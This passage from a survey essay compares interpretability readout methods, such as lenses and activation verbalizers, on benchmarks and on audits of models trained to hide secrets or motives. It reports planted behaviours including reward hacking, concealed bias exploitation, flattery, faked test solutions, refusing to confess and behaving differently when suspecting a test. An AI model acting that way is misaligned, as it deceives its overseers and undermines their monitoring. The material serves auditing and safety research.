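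A more radical reply is to judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what the model will do, rather than by whether it is true. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring how much more often people predict correctly with the explanation than without it, on inputs that the explanation didn't draw on. The predictions are checked against the model's behaviour, as in AObench's backtracking task. This works for ordinary models of any size and scores lenses and verbalizers on the same scale. However, it needs expensive studies with people, and it would undervalue a correct readout of something that never affects the output. It could also reward a verbalizer for making good guesses from the text, unless the people without the explanation also see the text.

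Barez and colleagues conclude in their survey that the field still lacks widely accepted standards for benchmarks and evaluation, even though they know of MIB, SAEBench, RAVEL and AxBench. Researchers optimise different methods for different objectives, which makes it hard to compare the improvements they report. Barez and colleagues also leave open whether explanations of a model's mechanisms have an objective ground truth. Their judgement seems right for readout methods but may be a little harsh for circuit finding, because MIB already provides common tasks and scores, even if few teams have used them.

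Barez and colleagues propose judging methods on five criteria: whether they attribute behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour they explain, whether their findings hold up under changes such as a new random seed, whether interventions confirm those findings, and whether people can understand and use the results. They acknowledge that nobody has yet turned these criteria into a shared benchmark. Their detailed recommendations cover SAEs, circuit discovery, probes and steering vectors. Their survey discusses lenses and verbalizers in a separate chapter but makes no recommendations for evaluating them.

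## Comparisons on auditing tasks

In an auditing task, an investigator tries to discover what a model is hiding or why it behaved strangely, and a readout method does well if it helps the investigator succeed. The investigator is usually another language model, so researchers can repeat an investigation many times with different tools. They can compare methods that produce word lists, paragraphs or SAE features, because the investigator has to turn each of these into an answer. They can also compare these with black-box methods, which use only a model's input and output text. If an investigator can expose a secret just by talking to the model, it doesn't need to read activations.

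### An answer key taken from one of the competitors

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an audit that directly compares the J-lens, SAEs and natural language autoencoders. Claude Opus 4.6 investigated six transcripts that it had produced itself. It received 18 claims about what it had represented while producing them and had to decide whether each claim was true. It could request readouts at any token. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 10, half for correctness and half for the quality of the evidence. The researchers ran every investigation ten times with each kind of readout.

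| Case | What the model had done | Claims | J-lens against autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation awareness | declined to blackmail an executive, without mentioning that this might be a test | 1 | about level |
| Planning in poetry | ended a couplet with "rabbit" | 4 | about level |
| Misreported tool calls | gave its own correct sum instead of a rigged calculator's wrong one | 4 | about level |
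| Answer thrashing | kept deriving 24 but answered 48 | 3 | about level |
| Language switching | answered an English message in Russian | 3 | 6.0 against 9.9 |
| Reward hacking | gave an even number when asked for an odd one, because the prompt promised a reward for even numbers | 3 | 4.5 against 10.0 |

The J-lens also did modestly better than SAEs on four claims and worse on one. Its two clear losses were on claims that a list of words could not settle. In the reward-hacking case, the J-lens gave "reward", "contestant" and "rejection", which the investigator considered weak evidence that the model suspected a test. In the language case, one claim was that the model represented the user as Russian before the first Russian cue, the word "vodka". The investigator rejected this claim because the J-lens listed no specifically Russian words that early.

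The answer key came from the paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues that introduced the autoencoders. They had reached their conclusions about these six cases largely by reading autoencoder descriptions, so a score of 10.0 mostly means that a second reader of such descriptions agreed with the first. The J-lens would have lost points for correctly contradicting an autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the key depends on a potentially unreliable tool, and treat the autoencoder's score as roughly the best possible.

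Independent evidence supports part of the answer key. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "vodka" with "champagne" and the model still answered in Russian. They later found training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language. So the model probably picked up on something before "vodka", and the J-lens probably missed it. The reward-hacking case is less clear. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the model represented the reward, but it doesn't show that the model suspected a test, and the J-lens lost points on the suspicion.

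The setup also restricted the J-lens to layer 71, the layer used in the autoencoder experiments, although a fitted J-lens can read any layer and the instructions advised the investigator to trust ideas that appeared at several layers. More seriously, no investigator worked from the transcripts alone, so the four ties could mean either that the J-lens is about as informative as an autoencoder at a fraction of the computation, or that the transcripts already revealed most of the answers.

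### Models that keep a secret

When researchers train a secret into a model, they know the correct answer without relying on any readout. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model organism: Taboo models, models that follow an encoded instruction without revealing what it says, and models that give advice suited to the user's gender while denying that they know it. A smaller language model then had to guess the secret from one exchange plus the output of one method. They chose a smaller auditor because people may one day have to audit models more capable than any auditor they trust.

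On ordinary prompts, where the model's replies contain clues, the logit lens, the embedding lens and SAEs mostly helped the auditor. Readouts from the original model, before it had learned any secret, did not help and sometimes misled the auditor, except on the encoded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. This control shows that the useful information came from the secret-keeping model and not just from the prompt. Word lists helped more than descriptions of SAE features, although secrets as short as a single word suit a lens.

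The harder prompts were direct requests for the secret, which the model usually refused. On these prompts, the best black-box methods, which control part of the text that the model continues from, succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender. Readouts also beat the baseline on these two secrets, but by less. Almost no method worked on Taboo. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse to name its word without retrieving it, so even a perfect readout could fail because the activations might not contain the word.

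Karvonen and colleagues later tested their activation oracles on the same three kinds of model. The oracles beat the best earlier white-box method (one with access to the model's internals) on all three.

| Secret | Best earlier white-box method | Its score | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taboo word | based on the logit lens | 4% | 21% |
| Encoded instruction | based on the logit lens | 52% | 59% |

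For the user's gender, the strongest white-box rival used SAEs. The oracles also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secrets, and they needed only one question where the earlier pipelines took up to four steps. (The researchers wrote two questions for each task and used the one that did better on separate validation prompts.)

The oracle's lead on the encoded instruction may not reflect a better reading of the model's state. Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that couldn't decode the instruction. The oracle was a version of Llama-3.3-70B, which could partly decode it, and it received activations from the whole prompt. It might therefore have recovered the encoded text by text inversion and then decoded it on its own. The Taboo result doesn't have this problem, because the word appears nowhere in the prompt.

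How researchers train the secret into a model also affects which methods look good. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo models on Taboo data alone. This biased the activations towards the secret and made white-box methods, including lenses, "unrealistically effective", in their words. When they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation, the advantage disappeared.

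### A hidden motive

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their investigator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a broader and harder task than finding a secret word. It examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. The habits arose because the model had learned from invented documents, including the fictitious Oxford study, that the systems that score answers during training have fixed biases, and had learned to exploit those biases without saying so. The investigator succeeded if it identified this common cause, regardless of how many habits it listed.

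Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the investigator, without access to the training data, succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them. This is the clearest case of a readout succeeding where conversation nearly always failed. SAEs did not reliably help. They had features for single habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. But when the investigator could search the pretraining data, it often found the invented documents almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing.

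Three choices favoured the autoencoder. It started from the model organism's weights, so it may already have contained information about the Oxford study. The researchers had also revised the grading rubric, which in their view gave too little credit for evidence from a model's internals. Under the new rubric, a report could win by finding internal evidence that the model labelled its habits as exploiting known biases, and a verbalizer can write such a label. They calibrated the grader against 22 reports they had marked by hand, which makes gross errors unlikely but doesn't show whether the standard favours one tool over another.

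The choice of layer probably mattered most. The successful autoencoder read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located a feature for these biases. Autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but never the underlying idea. An investigator facing an unfamiliar problem wouldn't know which layer to choose.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the J-lens on a model with the same kind of hidden motive. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the J-lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was 17 times 23. Neither word ever appeared for a comparison model without the motive. The logit lens showed neither word for the model with the motive, so the J-lens clearly beat it on this planted answer. But the researchers knew which two words to count. The lists also contained unremarkable words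 such as "assistant" and "bot", and nobody tested whether an investigator who didn't know the answer would have noticed "reward" and "bias".

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared more tools on many more models. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or faking solutions to programming tests. For each behaviour, they trained one copy on conversations that demonstrated it and another on documents that described it. They then made two versions of each copy, one trained less strongly than the other not to confess, which gave 56 models in all.

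The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always talk to the model and had at most one other tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and control over the text the model continues (three tools) | 34.5–35.0% |
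| The same three tools, with a helper model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Conversation and results from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Conversation and steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools (the logit lens, SAEs, activation oracles and two kinds of steering) did worse than the best black-box tools, and whether they helped depended on how the models had been trained. With the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations. With the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

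Among the readouts, activation oracles did best, beating conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens and SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. SAEs did help in some individual cases, though. One behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation that surfaced only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one of the easier models with this behaviour, the 16 runs went as follows:

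| Tool | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Conversation only | 1 |
| SAEs | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Helper model writing prompts (two of the three tools) | 15 |

Another behaviour was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped find it, but one of the helper-model tools found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

*AuditBench* found that tools helped little, if at all, on its hardest group of models, which were trained on conversations and then strongly trained not to confess. Nine of the twelve tools, which included white-box and black-box methods, did worse than conversation alone, and none did more than 2.1 points better. These results don't support the hope that readouts would be most useful on models that conversation can't expose.

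Sheshadri and colleagues describe a "tool-to-agent gap", in which a tool reveals relevant evidence but doesn't help the investigator. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE found features about competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator responded with generic puzzles and coding questions and missed the behaviour. Other tools distracted the investigator. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator pursued those instead. Sometimes the investigator didn't use the tools it had. It never had the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the runs where it could.

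These scores therefore depend on the filtering and the investigator as well as the readout itself. The SAE and oracle tools needed several rounds of filtering before the investigator could use their output, and the logit lens read layer 50 while the oracle read layer 40. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is also modest by late 2026 standards, and a better one might infer more from the same output. The ranking of white-box tools could easily change with more work on any of them. It also doesn't include the J-lens or natural language autoencoders, which appeared a few months later.

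### Usefulness and understanding

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 for a "pragmatic vision" for interpretability. They want researchers to start from a goal that matters for safety, measure progress on a proxy task (a checkable task that stands in for the goal) and try simple methods first. On this view, a readout has to be more useful than ordinary prompting or a probe, however attractive the theory behind it. The SAE's clue about competitive programming supports this view, because the readout looked successful by eye and only the audit showed that it hadn't helped.

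Practical tasks can also show when a method's own measure of quality has become misleading. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked twelve autoencoders for Qwen3-8B through 500 rounds of reinforcement learning. Scores on all their tests improved sharply in the first 100 rounds. After that, the autoencoders' descriptions became less useful for identifying how the model had solved a mathematics problem or when a piece of prose was written, even though reconstruction of the activations, the autoencoders' own measure of quality, kept improving.

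The main objection is that success on a proxy task does not necessarily show understanding. A readout can help an investigator because narrow training left an unusually obvious trace, as in Cywiński and colleagues' first draft, or because the verbalizer already contained the secret. In either case, it would fail on problems that arise in ordinary training, which are the ones people need to find.

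Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on odd behaviours that nobody had planted. They collected these from ordinary models and looked for prompt edits that removed them. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

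Claude Opus 4.8 then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and in some conditions it could also query an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or an SAE up to five times. None of the three tools improved its predictions overall on either of the two models. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after Claude Fable 5 tuned the prompts and settings for each tool overnight. The readouts helped with some predictions but misled the predictor on others. They usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the odd behaviour, but the autoencoder stated that the feature caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed it.

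This is strong evidence that success in planted audits doesn't automatically carry over. The researchers include inventors of both activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, so they had reason to hope for a different result. The result also fits what Jakkli and colleagues found when they tried oracles on unfamiliar tasks.

But predicting the effect of an edit is itself a proxy task, and a slightly odd one, since anyone who has the model can make the edit and see what happens. It may also require information that activations don't contain, in which case a readout could describe the model's state accurately and still fail the test. A model has to represent the parameter names to read them, but it doesn't need to represent what it would have written if they had been different. Bazzani and Mossing raise the possibility that this information is missing because results on their own test,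 of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, hardly changed with better or longer training.

They also found a case where a readout did beat the text. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age, native language or historical period, either from the text or from an autoencoder's descriptions of its own activations while it read that text. Qwen did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 ways of asking the question, so the autoencoder recovered information that Qwen had computed but couldn't report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text than Qwen was from either source, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would have had little use for the autoencoder here.

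A method can therefore help investigators without showing how the model works, and the reverse is also possible. Counting correct answers in an audit can't distinguish these cases, but interventions help. In the blackmail scenario, the J-lens listed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for these and related words. The share of responses in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. This connects the readout to the model's behaviour, which an investigator's correct guess does not do. The evidence is still not conclusive, because removing a word's direction also makes the model less likely to write the word. The model reasoned in writing before it acted, so its behaviour may have changed because of what it wrote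 rather than what it had silently recognised.

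## Which methods other researchers reuse

Besides benchmarks and audits, the methods researchers choose for their own questions provide some evidence of which methods are useful, since few people would keep using a tool that never helped them. But people also choose tools because they are well known or easy to run, so popularity is a weak guide to quality.

### Citing, comparing, using and borrowing

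A method gains one citation whether a paper builds on it, tests it, or only mentions it. In the paper on iLens, Banayeeanzade and colleagues built iLens around attention knockout, an existing technique for blocking attention between positions. They ran the logit lens as a baseline, mentioned SelfIE as a relative of Patchscopes without testing it, and cited the tuned lens to explain why they had left it out.

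Natural language autoencoders became a baseline within six months of their publication. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, Feng (2026) compared one with a language model that takes a direction in the residual stream and writes example texts for it. Feng's training rewarded texts whose own activations pointed in that direction. On Qwen3.6-27B, these texts matched new activations better than the autoencoder did. The two methods were about equally good at identifying the concept behind a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour. The second result is more informative, because the first test is close to what Feng's training rewarded.

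A method's use as a baseline is weak evidence that researchers think highly of it. They often pick a baseline because it is familiar and takes little compute, and they may run it carelessly or in an altered form, as Zhao and colleagues did with Patchscopes.

Researchers who use a method to study something else have to trust its output. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) used the logit lens to study how GPT-2 arrives at an answer that appears in one of several documents in its prompt, varying the number of documents and the position of the relevant one. *Layer-Order Inversion* similarly used Patchscopes to find out when each step of a question becomes readable.

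Outside researchers who use trained verbalizers this way are harder to find. Jakkli and colleagues, Bersia and Gaintseva, and Denamganaï all studied how well verbalizers work. This may be partly because these methods are newer, but the doubts those studies raised have probably also discouraged their use.

### Stars, downloads and released weights

GitHub, where most researchers publish their code, shows how many users have starred (bookmarked) a project. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, at one point recorded 512 stars for the tuned lens and 57 forks, which are copies that other people can modify. beam's *Is AlignmentResearch/tuned-lens still actively maintained?* (2026) reports 589 stars by May 2026, up from 587 a month earlier. The code had last changed in August 2025, and beam, which rates how active projects are, classed the project as "dying". The J-lens repository appeared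 in July 2026 and had 811 stars six days later, according to the tracking site SourcePulse.

The J-lens collected more stars in a week than the tuned lens had in over three years. This shows a lot of interest, but starring a repository takes one click, and Anthropic had just announced the method with a demo. A repository can also be inactive because its software is finished. That explanation is less convincing for the tuned lens, because the research organisations behind it, FAR and EleutherAI, warn in their documentation, *Tuned Lens*, that the package has not reached version 1.0 and that its interface will keep changing.

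The logit lens barely appears in such counts because nostalgebraist published it with a notebook that readers could run in a browser, and anyone who can load a model can write their own version in a few lines. Download counts are also incomplete, since Hugging Face stores Neuronpedia's fitted J-lenses but doesn't track how often people download them.

Released weights are more useful evidence, because they determine which models a newcomer can study without training anything. AlignmentResearch's *tuned-lens* collection on Hugging Face contains tuned lenses for GPT-2 and for models from groups such as EleutherAI and Facebook. The latest one listed is for Llama 3 8B, a 2024 model. Someone who wants to use the tuned lens on a 2026 model will probably have to train one, which may partly explain why recent papers leave it out.

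Ready-made weights also spread mistakes. AlignmentResearch removed a set of Llama lenses that its contributors had trained incorrectly. Anyone who had used them as a baseline would have underestimated the tuned lens.

### What a method costs on a new model

| Method | What a user must do first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | nothing | |
| Patchscopes | choose a target prompt, a position and a layer | |
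| Tuned lens | train a matrix and a vector for each layer | about 65 million tokens of text |
| J-lens | compute a matrix for each layer | about 6 hours on a laptop for a model with 1.3 billion parameters |
| Activation oracle | fine-tune a second model | 10 hours on an H100 for Qwen3-8B |
| Natural language autoencoder | train two more models, partly by reinforcement learning | about 576 H100-hours for Gemma-3-27B |

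Researchers can apply the logit lens to a new model without training anything. In 2021, nostalgebraist added a second notebook to *interpreting GPT* that applied the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters.

Patchscopes needs no training either, but Banayeeanzade and colleagues write that people use it less than the logit lens because moving activations between prompts is complicated. This is plausible, since the user has to choose several settings, and when the output makes no sense, it is hard to tell whether the activation or the target prompt caused the problem.

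The inventors of a resource-intensive method can spare other researchers most of the work by releasing what they trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained autoencoders for several open models, along with their training code. Karvonen and colleagues released their oracles, which let Jakkli and colleagues test them. Outsiders can test little of the oracle lens because its inventors have released only one layer.

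### The J-lens in other people's hands

The J-lens shows how much a well-prepared release can reduce the work of reusing a method. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, announced the code and a demo made with Neuronpedia. Anthropic licensed the code for anyone to use and change, and included the prompts from its replication experiments and lens evaluations.

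Fitting takes little compute, mainly because it needs little text. Gurnee and colleagues found that fitting on ten texts worked nearly as well as fitting on the default thousand, with a hundredth of the compute.

*jspace-lenses*, a page by an outside user, describes a fit for a DeepSeek coding model with 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 numbers per activation. The fit used 40 Wikipedia passages and took about six hours on an Apple laptop, or nine minutes per passage. At that rate, ten passages would take an hour and a half, and a thousand more than six days.

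Nanda's group fitted a J-lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters. Using four prompts, this took about an hour on eight H200 processors, or about eight H200-hours. Karvonen and colleagues needed 90 H200-hours, more than ten times as much, to train an oracle for a 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison slightly favors the J-lens, because the Qwen model uses only about 17 billion of its parameters for each token. Nanda's group found that the lens did reasonably well on their tests, but say they didn't test it thoroughly.

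Some users have changed the estimator to save more time. A different collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, offers a lens for Qwen2.5-7B fitted on a thousand prompts with what is known as a Hutchinson estimator. This method avoids computing the Jacobian $J$ row by row. It draws random vectors $v$ whose entries are independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and uses the identity

$$\mathbb{E}\big[v\,(v^\top J)\big] = J$$

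One backward pass gives $v^\top J$, and averaging over many random vectors gives a noisy estimate of the whole matrix $J$. The page lists 32 projections, while the exact method would need 3,584 backward passes. If that means 32 projections per prompt, the estimate needs about 112 times fewer backward passes.

Other researchers wrote their own code for the method. *JLence*, written in the belief that no public code existed, implements it in a few hundred lines and runs it on a laptop with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Its results agree with direct measurements of small changes to within 1% or 2%.

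Researchers have produced many different J-lenses. The DeepSeek fit skips the first 16 positions of each text, while Nanda's group skipped four. *jacobian lens*, another folder on Hugging Face, used 100 texts. Such choices can matter a lot, since skipping early positions changed the results about twentyfold in the attempt on GPT-2. Two papers that report a score for "the J-lens" may therefore have used quite different matrices, which supports Banayeeanzade and colleagues' objection to fitted lenses.

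Lenses that need little compute have let people ask new questions. *small models have a global workspace* uses a home desktop to investigate whether small models have anything like the shared working memory that Gurnee and colleagues describe in Claude. The post reports that some do, and that this depends on modern pretraining, not on size or instruction-tuning. But if a lens works badly on older models, they will appear to have no working memory even if they do.

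While replicating the paper, Nanda's group noticed that Chinese tokens meaning roughly "what does this mean" appeared in Qwen's J-lens lists after ambiguous sentences. They weren't looking for this, which is a good sign for a tool meant to suggest hypotheses.

### Borrowed parts

Researchers often reuse part of a method without the rest of it. The J++-lens, for example, openly borrows from both the J-lens and the R-lens. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, the weights it gives to clusters of activations mostly serve to discard those with poor readouts, and it can replace a J-lens in existing software. They report that it finds intermediate concepts better than either earlier lens, but ask readers to treat the work like preliminary results from a lab meeting.

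There are now enough of these descendants that mischief (2026) drew a family tree of them in *the logit lens zoo*, a post from late November. mischief also recommends a table from MATS, a research training programme, for choosing between lenses, and WorkspaceBench, a benchmark for this kind of lens. WorkspaceBench is closer to a shared test for lenses than the prompts researchers had been borrowing from Gurnee and colleagues.

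The LatentQA dataset is probably the most widely reused part of any verbalizer. Activation oracles are trained partly on it, and Bauer and colleagues point out that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used it to teach an autoencoder to answer questions. The oracles are also trained to predict nearby tokens, a task called "past lens" or "future lens" after the idea that Pal and colleagues had tested on GPT-J.

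Bauer and colleagues think the LatentQA data are poor. The questions often concern details of a complicated prompt that an activation may not preserve, so a verbalizer trained on them learns to guess. The questions are also about what a user wrote, whereas researchers usually read activations to learn what the model is doing with it. That would explain why Bauer and colleagues' own oracles improved so much when they replaced the dataset. They expect autoencoders trained to answer questions to benefit too, but didn't test this.

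If they are right, one dataset has been limiting several methods. A comparison between those methods couldn't reveal the problem, because all of them would share it. Reuse can also make a test less independent of the method it tests. For example, AObench includes several model organisms from the paper that introduced activation oracles.

Parts of one method don't always work in another. Bauer and colleagues tried inserting activations into an oracle the way autoencoders do, by replacing a token's embedding with the activation at a fixed scale. On Qwen3-8B, every run that did this did clearly worse than runs with the original oracle formula, though they didn't formally test the difference. They still expect autoencoders to become a better starting point for training oracles. One of their suggestions is to have an autoencoder describe the same activation many times and write questions only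 about topics that most of the descriptions mention.

### Monitors in production

The highest-stakes use is at Anthropic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are forming the basis of monitors the company runs in production. His team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

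Researchers want to read hidden states partly because reading a model's written reasoning may become less effective. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A company that runs a monitor has to pay for the computation and deal with false alarms, so its decision to run one is much better evidence of usefulness than a star on GitHub. But Anthropic also invented the J-lens and natural language autoencoders, and it would naturally try its own tools first. A monitor can also be useful without being the best one. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's text catches 90 of 100 harmful actions, and one that reads its activations catches only 20. If those 20 include eight of the ten that the first monitor missed,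 the second is well worth running, even though it would rank far behind in a direct comparison.

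## Why new methods appear faster than comparisons

Comparisons fall behind partly because each new method adds one pair to test for every method that already exists, and the people who introduce it usually test it against only a few of them. If researchers test every new method against three older ones, they will have covered 39 of the 105 possible pairs (37%) by the time there are 15 methods. By the time there are 30, they will have covered 19%, even though they still test each new method against three others. A shared benchmark avoids this because 30 methods need only 30 runs, compared with 435 separate comparisons.

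Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, counted 90 papers on interpretability and analysis at two leading language-processing conferences in 2020 and 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any track they compared.

But arithmetic doesn't explain why researchers compare their methods with so few others. People in the field have proposed several other causes, some supported only by opinion.

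### Possible causes

One complaint is that the field rewards novelty more than checking. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write that researchers with deadlines to meet gain little prestige or career benefit from checking other people's results. This is plausible, but they give no data. Peer reviewers can't have caused much of the gap between new readout methods and comparisons, because several of the best-known methods didn't need their approval to be published. Nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens on a blog, Blank and colleagues introduced the R-lens on a forum, and Anthropic published the J-lens itself. A preference for novelty could still matter if ordinary readers have it too.

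Citation data offer some indirect evidence that researchers rarely compare methods. Mosbach and colleagues built a graph of 185,384 papers and used labels from the search engine Semantic Scholar to show why one paper cites another. Researchers cited influential interpretability papers mostly as background, less often to use their methods, and least often to compare results. But 40% of the 50 most cited papers were analyses, which often give later researchers no score to compare against. The graph also centres on conference papers up to 2023, not the forums and company blogs where the logit lens and the J-lens appeared.

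Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people, most of whom did not work on interpretability. When asked what the field lacked, 25% of those who answered mentioned a unified understanding, and 10% mentioned that nobody agrees on which methods are reliable, so it is unclear how to evaluate the work. People answered in their own words, so others may have shared these views without mentioning them.

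There is even less evidence about short research programmes. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe MATS as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. A short placement might push newcomers towards a quick new method, but it could just as easily push them towards testing an existing one, because that is a well-defined project. Blank and Bhatia were MATS scholars when they helped Nanda replicate the J-lens, and the three then introduced a new lens together. This is only one case, but it suggests that the programme leaves room for both kinds of work.

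The evidence for a split between research communities is much better. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe two groups that study language models in similar ways. One grew out of academic language processing and has had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. The other grew out of AI safety, and until mid-2023 it shared most of its work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. The reading lists in its popular guides often start in 2021 or 2022. One guide credited activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation and see what changes, to a 2022 paper, although two teams had applied the technique to neural networks in 2020. Academics complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing old tools and ignoring better baselines.

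Saphra and Wiegreffe write from the academic side, but the separate venues are documented. Researchers can't test a method they have never heard of, so the split probably prevented some comparisons. It explains less about the comparisons missing in 2026. Banayeeanzade and colleagues knew about the tuned lens and gave reasons for leaving it out, and Zhao and colleagues discussed natural language autoencoders without testing them. The two communities had also begun to share speakers and venues by 2024.

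Closed models rule out some comparisons. Outsiders can't run another lens on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and they can test the oracle lens only on the one layer that Anthropic released. But they can often run the same methods on an open model, as Nanda's group did with the J-lens. Closed models therefore make it hard to check a particular result, but they are a smaller obstacle to comparing two methods. For verbalizers, the expense of training is probably a bigger obstacle to comparison than closed models are.

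Methods also have different purposes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Reverse engineering means splitting a network into parts and trying to work out what each part does. Concept-based interpretability means starting from a concept, such as truthfulness, and looking for the parts that correspond to it. SAEs are used for reverse engineering and probes for concept-based interpretability.

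For readout methods, the best-supported of these causes is that methods have different purposes, since the tuned lens and the J-lens swap places in the ranking when the score changes. That is a reason to report two scores rather than skip the comparison. Sharkey and colleagues themselves offer a standard that covers both approaches. They define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal.

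### The case for stricter testing

Lan and colleagues take up a 2023 complaint by Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, that interpretability researchers relied too much on hand-picked examples, toy tasks and explanations that merely looked right. He argued that they should judge a tool for finding faults in AI systems against anything else that does the same job, and that they need benchmarks to do so.

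One of Casper's examples is a method for generating images that show what a neuron in an image model responds to. Its inventors had checked their interpretations against real pictures that activated the same neuron, and Casper asked why one shouldn't just use the real pictures. When another group tested both on people, the real pictures were more helpful for predicting the neuron's responses. The text-only baseline for verbalizers similarly tests whether a simpler method would do, and the comparison was just as unfavorable to LatentQA.

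Casper wrote before most verbalizers existed, and part of the complaint is now out of date. Researchers now test readouts on models with tens of billions of parameters and in audits with planted secrets. Hand-picked examples are still common, though, and the oracle lens's inventors offered little other evidence for it.

Lan and colleagues worry mainly about people who must act on a finding. They cite the conflicting studies of group operations. A hospital or a regulator that had read only the first two would not have known which to trust. (Fazl Barez, who helped write this proposal, is also first author of the survey that found no widely accepted standards, so the two are not independent complaints.)

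### The case for variety

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants the field to carry on in much the same "creative, chaotic way". He has seen neural networks and text generation move from the margins of AI to its centre, and he worries about steering people away from topics that turn out to matter. The worry is reasonable, but his examples are ideas that succeeded, and many other ideas were neglected for good reason.

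Potts also asks for more concrete successes and doesn't argue against testing. He admits that he can't yet point to a clear case where interpretability made AI safer. He gives the example of a version of GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. As far as the public knows, people found the problem by watching what the model did, and no analysis of its activations helped explain or fix it.

A better argument for variety is that an early benchmark can reward the wrong thing. Suppose everyone had agreed in 2023 to score lenses on how well they predict the model's next token. The tuned lens would have scored best and the J-lens would have done badly. Its inventors might have abandoned it before anyone learned that it was better at finding intermediate concepts in Claude. But this danger comes from relying on a single score. A benchmark that also measured how well lenses find intermediate concepts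 would have shown the J-lens's strength.

### When unreliable methods agree

In his review of the global workspace paper, Nanda gives another reason to want many methods, arguing that even unreliable ones are useful because they can confirm one another. This works only if they don't make the same mistakes.

Suppose a concept is present in 20% of activations. Each of two methods reports it in 60% of the cases where it is present and 10% of the cases where it is absent. If one method reports the concept, the probability that it is really there is 60%. If both report it and their errors are independent, the probability rises to

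$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6^2}{0.2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.8 \times 0.1^2} = 0.90$$

Now suppose that the second method repeats half of the first one's false reports, perhaps because both overrate the same words. They then make the same false report in 5% of the cases where the concept is absent, instead of 1%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.6^2}{0.2 \times 0.6^2 + 0.8 \times 0.05} = 0.64$$

In this case, the second method has added almost nothing.

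Many readout methods share a source of error. The logit lens, the tuned lens, the J-lens, the R-lens and iLens all finish by multiplying by the same unembedding. If the unembedding gives some tokens high scores for reasons unrelated to the activation, those tokens may appear in several methods' lists. Nanda suspects something like this happens when the J-lens lists English words for text in other languages. English tokens may have larger vectors in the unembedding, which would make their scores vary more and put them in the top few more often.

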